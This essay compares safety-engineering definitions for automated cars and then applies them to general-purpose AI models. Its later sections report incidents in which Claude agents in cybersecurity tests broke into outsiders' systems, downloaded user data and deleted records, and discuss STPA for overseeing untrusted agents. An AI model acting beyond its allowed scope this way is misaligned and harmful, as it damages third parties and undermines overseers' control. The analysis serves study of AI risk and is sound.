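A developer could choose positive risk balance, which requires only that automated cars cause less harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen trace the idea to a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission. The commission also proposed restrictions, such as a ban on choosing crash victims by their personal characteristics, but companies usually mention only the comparison with human drivers.

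It is hard to compare a fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. If human drivers kill one person in 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. At the 2 million miles a week that Waymo was covering in late 2025, that would take almost three years. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update may invalidate the earlier experience, and that the human rate itself varies with many factors. A company can make its cars look better by comparing them with people who drive older cars or on worse roads.

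An assessor could still reject a weak limit, because UL 4600 requires the safety case to be "compelling", but the standard contains no figure that the assessor could cite.

### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman (2023) says in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that he is the primary author of UL 4600, so the proposal to change its definitions comes partly from its main author. Koopman and Widen argue that automated driving exposes four gaps in the existing definitions. All concern work that human drivers used to do.

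Cars operate in an open world, so developers cannot list everything a car will meet. ISO 21448 relies on developers finding enough of the dangerous scenarios before release, which may not be possible if there are a great many hazards and each is very rare. Suppose 100,000 hazards each occur once in 10 billion kilometres. A car would meet one every 100,000 kilometres on average. In 3 million kilometres of testing, engineers would find about 30, and fixing all of them would lower that rate by only 0.03%. Koopman and Widen think UL 4600 deals with this better because it uses indicators to keep checking the safety case after release.

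**Enforcing the car's own limits.** A safety case usually covers a given use in a given environment, so somebody has to notice when the environment changes. A pilot can decline to fly into a storm, but a driverless car has to detect on its own that it is outside its limits. This is difficult if the relevant feature was missing from its training data. For example, if the data included too few people in yellow clothing, the car might not recognise a construction worker as a person.

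A car can avoid every collision and still cause problems for others. A human driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead will probably take another street, but a robotaxi that does not identify the smoke as a sign of fire may drive into the middle of the emergency. Koopman and Widen's suggested rules of behaviour are intended to address such problems.

**Law and ethics.** Some legal and ethical limits are hard to express as hazards and may reduce the total benefit. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that lowers total deaths but kills more emergency workers at roadside crash scenes. They also worry about where the risk falls. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 (15%) were near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The district is also one of the busiest for emergency calls, so the figure alone does not show that the companies treated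 it unfairly.

Their new definitions replace a single limit on risk with a list of conditions. A **safety constraint** is a limitation that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk or on other aspects of the system. A system is **acceptable** if its safety case shows that it meets all of its safety constraints. A fleet that halved total deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths would meet a constraint on total deaths but fail one on pedestrian deaths, and no success on the first would make the fleet acceptable.

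**Loss** becomes any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and "negative societal externalities", which would include a blocked street. **Risk** combines the probability of a loss "or pattern of losses" with how important the consequences are to stakeholders. The pattern matters because 11 minor incidents in one district may be more serious than the same number spread across a city.

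The revised definition of a safety case also drops the reference to a given environment and requires the argument to be "sound", whereas UL 4600 requires it to be "valid". In logic, a sound argument is a valid one whose assumptions are also true.

The new definitions do not include one for "hazard". Engineers would still do hazard analysis, but they would use it to check every safety constraint, so the meaning of "hazard" would no longer determine what they had to look for.

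New definitions also remove the need to read the old ones broadly, which companies can refuse to do when a narrower reading would cost less to follow. Koopman and Widen accept that ISO 26262 may keep its narrower terms, as long as a team that uses the wider ones can still conform to it.

### Objections

The new definition of loss has no obvious limit. Taxi drivers' lost income and heavier traffic are also negative effects on society, and a safety team that had to consider them would have less time for hazards such as brake failure. Koopman and Widen allow for very low severity ratings and accept that designers cannot assess every wider risk before release. This reduces the work but doesn't define which losses a team can leave out.

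Constraints can also conflict, as in case D, where protecting the child is at odds with protecting the driver behind. The list of constraints shows the conflict, but the developer still has to weigh one person's risk against another's to decide which constraint to relax, and how far.

Auditors would have a harder job as well. Under ISO 26262 they can check that each hazardous event has a rating and a safety goal. To judge a safety case, they must follow a long argument and look for what is missing, and two competent auditors may disagree. Performance indicators help, since anyone with the fleet's data can check whether an indicator has crossed its threshold, but the developer usually chooses the thresholds.

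A company could also choose the least demanding interpretation of "stakeholder". Koopman and Widen say that their definition implicitly requires developers to identify everyone whom losses might affect, which would include cyclists and fire crews. But they also want standards to be explicit, so by their own criterion this requirement should be stated outright.

*Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) later repeated the definitions without narrowing them. The slides compare three descriptions of food, "poison", "non-toxic" and "edible". Absence of unreasonable risk corresponds to "non-toxic" because it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall.

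### The rules of 2026

The newest rules for automated driving mostly follow the outcome-based approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of two texts with similar technical content.

One is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, probably including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which the United States, China and Canada may use as a model for their own rules. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States, where vehicle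 standards have to be specific and objective, will almost certainly not copy it into law.

China has moved faster. Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative described the national rules as based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions.

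The UN texts require a safety case, audited safety management and monitoring after release. Sidley quotes the draft technical regulation as requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The quoted requirement does not mention malfunction, and Sidley notes that the regulation sets no numerical limits. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must obey traffic law, so a rolling stop at an empty junction would break the rules even though it hurts nobody.

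The comparison with a careful driver also gives fairly clear answers in the harder cases. Such a driver would normally make way for a fire engine, so a robotaxi that blocks one falls short. In case D, a careful driver would also brake hard for the child, so the stop would probably be acceptable as long as the car had not been going too fast beforehand.

Manufacturers keep some freedom to define what they must achieve, as under UL 4600. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a draft that would have them explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver is, with no single approach presumed better. Unlike under UL 4600, an authority reviews the safety case, and under the UN Regulation it can refuse approval.

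The guidance could still bring back a restriction on causes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE proposed wording in May 2026 under which performance issues are an unreasonable risk only when "deviations, degradations, or limitations" in the system's capabilities make them so. If a fleet's correct stops kept injuring drivers behind its vehicles, the manufacturer could then argue that the injuries were not an unreasonable risk because the brakes had worked correctly.

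## Can these definitions describe the hazards of capable AI models?

The standards compared so far deal with machines that have a particular job, such as braking, scanning or flying, but a general-purpose AI model has many. It answers questions, writes programs and, as an agent, carries out long tasks using other software. An engineer applying one of the definitions to it must first decide what the system is and what its makers wanted it to do.

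### A mole, a cipher and a break-in

Suppose a man describes a mole to an AI model, and the output wrongly identifies the mole as harmless. This delays his visit to a doctor by six months, and by then the cancer has spread.

A correct answer can also be dangerous. Digital signatures let a browser check that it has reached a bank's real website. HAWK was a candidate for a US signature standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one of its Claude models to look for weaknesses in HAWK. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics after about 60 hours of work costing roughly $100,000. This reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor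 of about 67 million.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack hurt no one. Its designers withdrew it, and *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) calls this good news because the review process had worked. But the same skill could do harm elsewhere. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have received too little scrutiny and may contain weaknesses that models will soon be able to find. Criminals already try to use such models, and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes attempts in seven areas, including fraud and cyber operations.

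An agent can do harm by pursuing its task too far. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing.

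### Equipment, items and intent

IEC 61508 places hazards in the equipment under control. The mole example presents the same difficulty as the app that calls a poisonous mushroom edible, because the only equipment is a working phone. If a thief used a model to break a bank's cipher, the equipment at risk would be the bank's computers. The model doesn't control them, and an engineer who counted them as equipment under control would have to include every computer that anyone might attack. The standard does require engineers to look for hazards from malevolent action, so the thief falls within the analysis.

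The break-ins fit IEC 61508 much better. The model and its test machines are the equipment, and the barrier between them and the internet is the safety function, like the light curtain around the factory robot. The barrier's misconfiguration was a systematic fault. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had run without internet access, as intended. An engineer could assign the barrier a SIL, but perhaps not the model, since the draft third edition excludes AI for which no adequate safety methods are known. However, many useful agents need a connection to outside systems, so isolation is mainly useful for tests.

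To apply ISO 26262, the engineer has to choose an item, which could be the trained model, the model together with its filters and tools, or the developer's whole service. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says such boundaries are hard to draw because companies adapt and reuse models across industries, often within other companies' products. In the break-ins, the open connection was plainly a malfunction if the item includes the test network, but if the item is only the model, the engineer has to ask whether the model departed from its design intent.

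Developers write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. These presumably rule out telling a man that his cancer is harmless, so the false answer is unintended behaviour. But ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance, and a model that sometimes gets medicine wrong with no fault in its code or hardware resembles the camera blinded by low sun in case C. In the HAWK research, the model successfully did what the researchers asked. Nothing departed from design intent, so there was no hazard as ISO 26262 defines the term.

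Some of these events may not count as harm under the standards, whatever their causes. In one of the break-ins, the model downloaded a company's user data and deleted records. Neither act is harm under the car standards. IEC 61508 includes damage to property in its definition, so it might count the deletion but probably not the download.

### Which specification was insufficient?

The mole case fits ISO 21448 well. The model's limited medical knowledge is a performance insufficiency, and the man's question is the triggering condition. HAWK fits less well, because the danger comes from the model's skill at mathematics. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, and in this case a more limited model would have been safer.

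An engineer could instead call the model's specification insufficient because it allows attacks on ciphers. On the broad reading, it is insufficient if such an attack contributes to hazardous behaviour. But because the specification allows these attacks, the researchers could also use the model to find HAWK's weakness before anyone relied on HAWK. ISO 21448 also covers a failure to prevent foreseeable misuse, but its examples concern careless drivers, so applying it to thieves stretches the definition further.

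The break-ins are a clearer case of an insufficient specification, as the Zave–Jackson formula shows. The requirement was that the exercise affect nobody outside it. The specification was, in effect, to search whatever machines the model could reach. This satisfied the requirement only under the domain assumption that the model could reach nothing outside the exercise, which was false.

The testers could have repaired the specification by listing the permitted machines. The requirement would then have followed from it even with an open connection, provided that the model obeyed the list, but that is not a safe assumption either. Anthropic later built tests that recreated parts of the incidents, including one that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. One of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5, was still willing to act against outsiders.

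The table applies each set of rules as if it covered AI models. It treats every example as one in which a person is injured, so the results don't depend on how the rules define harm.

| Rules | False answer about a mole | Thief uses a model to break a live cipher | Agent breaks into an outside system |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Hazard, but with no obvious equipment | Hazard, in equipment the model doesn't control | Hazard, with isolation as the safety function |
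| ISO 26262 | Probably excluded as nominal performance | Not a hazard | Hazard if the item includes the network, or if intent includes sparing outsiders |
| ISO 21448 | Performance insufficiency | Only by stretching "insufficient" or "misuse" | Insufficiency of specification |
| ISO 14971 | Hazard, if the model has a medical use | Foreseeable misuse, if the model has a stated use | Hazard, whatever the cause |
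| Aircraft rules | The model doesn't perform as intended | Not a failure condition | Failure condition, because of a configuration error |
| UL 4600 | Loss | Loss | Loss |

The two entries with "if" for ISO 14971 are a serious limitation, because that standard's analysis starts from an intended use.

### Giving the model a defined scope

One response is to specify what the model will be used for. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess a general model's risk across all its possible uses. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, not a generic vehicle. Khlaaf proposes that developers define an operational design domain, as makers of automated cars do, and assess the risk of each application separately.

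Analysts would then work through five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. One of Khlaaf's sample entries, similar to the mole example, describes a program that recognises skin cancer but was trained on too few pictures of some groups of patients. The triggering event is its use on a patient who is not white, and the effect is a greater chance of missing the cancer, even if no part is broken.

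A defined scope also makes the risk easier to calculate. Suppose one health answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, one user in 20 acts on such a mistake, and one in 50 of those is injured. The probability of injury is then

1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/1,000,000

per answer. At 20 million health questions a day, that makes 20 injuries a day. If only doctors used the model and they caught nine mistakes out of ten, the risk would fall to one injury in 10 million answers, even though the model was no better at medicine. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of such probabilities to future work, because a model's designers determine how it learns but not what it learns.

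Khlaaf also criticises developers for equating safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems' goals and behaviour fit human values. In Khlaaf's terms, alignment is a kind of system requirement. Safety engineers must also consider the harm a system could do while meeting its requirements, including harm "due to the intent itself". For example, a car that has to move into the correct lane before a turn could do so and still cause a crash by cutting in too sharply. A separate safety requirement prevents it from forcing another driver to brake hard.

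This distinction covers both case D and the thief, but a defined scope helps less against the thief. A model's scope can sensibly include cryptographic research, and HAWK fell within it. The danger comes from someone using the same skill outside the scope. The maker of a driverless car can have it stop when it leaves its operating domain, but a developer that releases a model for anyone to download cannot stop it when someone uses it outside its scope.

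### Looking for unsafe control

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not require a failed part or a complete specification. It grew out of Leveson's work on accidents in which every component worked as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an AI company's internal use of an agent that the company did not fully trust.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, then list the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and reviewers as well as software. For every control action, such as an instruction to stop, they ask whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. Applied to the break-ins, these might be:

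- **Nobody gives the instruction.** The testers never tell the model which systems are in scope.
- **The instruction itself is dangerous.** The testers start the exercise while the internet connection is open.
- **It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** They check the connection only after the exercise has begun.
- **It lasts too long or stops too soon.** They let a run continue for hours after the model has left the exercise.

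Finally, they work out why each of these might happen. Mylius found technical, human, organisational and operational causes, as well as missing feedback. A bug could stop a safeguard from working, or staff could put off a shutdown because they were under pressure to finish their research. A shutdown could also come too late even if the procedure worked perfectly.

The study demonstrated STPA on a published scenario rather than a real company's system, and did not measure how many of these causes a less structured search would have missed. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same ones. The paper also mentions a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months. Their analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset. The pilot shows that STPA need not take much staff time, but it provides little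 evidence about AI because it concerned the reliability of online services.

Mylius contrasts STPA with traditional methods, in which a hazard typically arises from a component failure. That is a fair description of ISO 26262, but neither Guide 51 nor IEC 61508 defines a hazard that way. STPA defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. This resembles the broad definition in *Definitions and Terminology*, under which an airliner's routine flight would be a hazard.

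STPA analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. In the HAWK example, if the hazard is "the model can break ciphers", the constraint is that the model must not be able to break them, which would also rule out the research. A better hazard is "an attack becomes known before people can replace the cipher". The constraint then concerns who learns of the result and when. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in late July. An STPA analyst could examine this disclosure as a control action that can happen at the right or wrong time.

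### Safety cases that start from capabilities

Leading AI companies have started to adopt safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that much of this work has departed from the engineering practice it borrows from. Safety engineers first describe the system and its surroundings, then identify hazards, and build the argument throughout development. Work on AI safety cases tends to start with a finished model and argue that tests have revealed no dangerous capabilities. By contrast, engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of the decisions they made while designing it, and testing is only one step in the argument.

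Feakins and colleagues also object to deciding in advance that only catastrophes count. They cite a paper by Clymer and colleagues that limits its analysis to harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. They ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do damage on this scale. Under Guide 51's definition it is a hazard anyway, and the size of the harm belongs in the estimate of risk. This matters in the mole example, where no single false answer comes near the limit but 20 injuries a day add up to 7,300 a year.

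They adopt Guide 51's terms but don't use them entirely consistently. They give chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as an example of a hazardous event, but a capability isn't an event, because a model has it all the time. It fits the definition of a hazard better, and the hazardous event would be somebody using it. Separating them lets engineers ask how often the event happens as well as how capable the model is.

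### Rules that name capability as a source of risk

Some newer schemes treat a model's abilities as a concern in themselves. The EU's AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a developer may have extra duties even if its model has never malfunctioned. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Act's code of practice distinguishes several sources of such risk, including capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks, propensities such as a tendency to make things up, and affordances such as the tools and access a model has.

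These sources match the three examples quite well. The false medical answer comes from a propensity, and the thief exploits a capability. The break-ins combined a capability, a propensity to continue the task, and an affordance the testers did not mean to provide. An engineer can identify these sources without deciding whether anything was faulty or insufficient.

The latest International AI Safety Report divides risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* names misleading information as an example of a malfunction. A summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) classes possible loss of control as a malfunction and cyberattacks as malicious use. The systemic category covers effects on jobs and human autonomy, so "systemic" has a different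 meaning here than in EU law.

Under this division, the false answer and the break-ins are malfunctions, and the thief's attack is malicious use. The report therefore uses "malfunction" in its ordinary sense but does not require a malfunction for every risk. In ISO 26262, by contrast, a hazard must result from a malfunction.

Definitions of an AI incident are similarly broad. The OECD's definition, as beSpacific quotes it, covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, including violations of rights, injury and damage to property. The copied user data would probably count. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has almost the same wording, with "failure" in place of "malfunction".

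The OECD's incident monitor classed the HAWK research as an "AI Hazard" because the research could plausibly lead to harm later. An AI system generated this label, which is not an official OECD view, and the reasoning given for it is poor. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), the finding points to a risk that AI and quantum computers could break Bitcoin's cryptography. But the attack works only on HAWK, which nobody was using, and finding the flaw before deployment probably lowered the risk. The lasting hazard is the model's skill, which existed before the finding and could be used to find flaws in other ciphers.

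Naming capability as a source of risk does not show how large the risk is. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often set capability thresholds at which they must add safeguards, whereas other industries would limit the probability and severity of harm. The aircraft limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours describes an outcome, but a threshold such as "can find flaws in standard ciphers" describes only what a model can do. Two models with the same skill would both reach that threshold, even if a dozen researchers used one and anybody could download the other.

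Ziosi and colleagues also distinguish hazards, which have an inherent property that can do harm, from other sources of risk, such as poor data or unclear authority. High voltage, one of their examples of a hazard, is a good comparison for a capable model. The same property makes high voltage useful and dangerous, and engineers manage it without calling it a defect.

### Is every harmful output a malfunction?

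A defender of the malfunction-based definition can reply that no developer wants its model to hurt people, so every harmful output would cross some limit the developer intended and would count as a malfunction.

This is largely convincing for the mole and the break-ins. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* first described three of the incidents, which the company then considered closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, acted recklessly and were misaligned in their behaviour. Their behaviour, as well as the open connection, therefore departed from what the makers wanted.

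Calling this a malfunction doesn't identify what engineers should repair. Anthropic looked in the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive root cause. The behaviour also fits neither of IEC 61508's two kinds of failure well. It doesn't resemble a random hardware failure, because it did not come from a part wearing out. A systematic failure should recur whenever the same conditions do, but in a simulated version of the exercise Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action only about 80% of the time. Newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time.

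The reply is weaker when the output is correct. Suppose a bank's engineer and a thief each ask a model to attack the cipher the bank uses, and it gives both the same answer. That answer helps the engineer replace the cipher, but it also helps the thief rob the bank. If only the answer to the thief counts as a malfunction, nobody could find the malfunction by examining the model, because the model did the same thing both times.

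The developer could set a limit in advance, for example by giving such answers only to people whose identity it has checked. If the thief still got an answer, the system would have malfunctioned. But the developer would set that limit only after recognising that the skill was dangerous, as with the chemical plant and its neighbours. A developer might also release the model knowing it had this skill, expecting it to help defenders more than thieves. The bank's loss would then be a harm the developer had accepted, like the broken wrist in case D.

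If even an accepted harm counted as a malfunction, because it breached a deeper intention that nobody get hurt, then every harm would come from a malfunction. The words "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" in the ISO 26262 definition would exclude nothing, and the definition would mean the same as the one in Guide 51.
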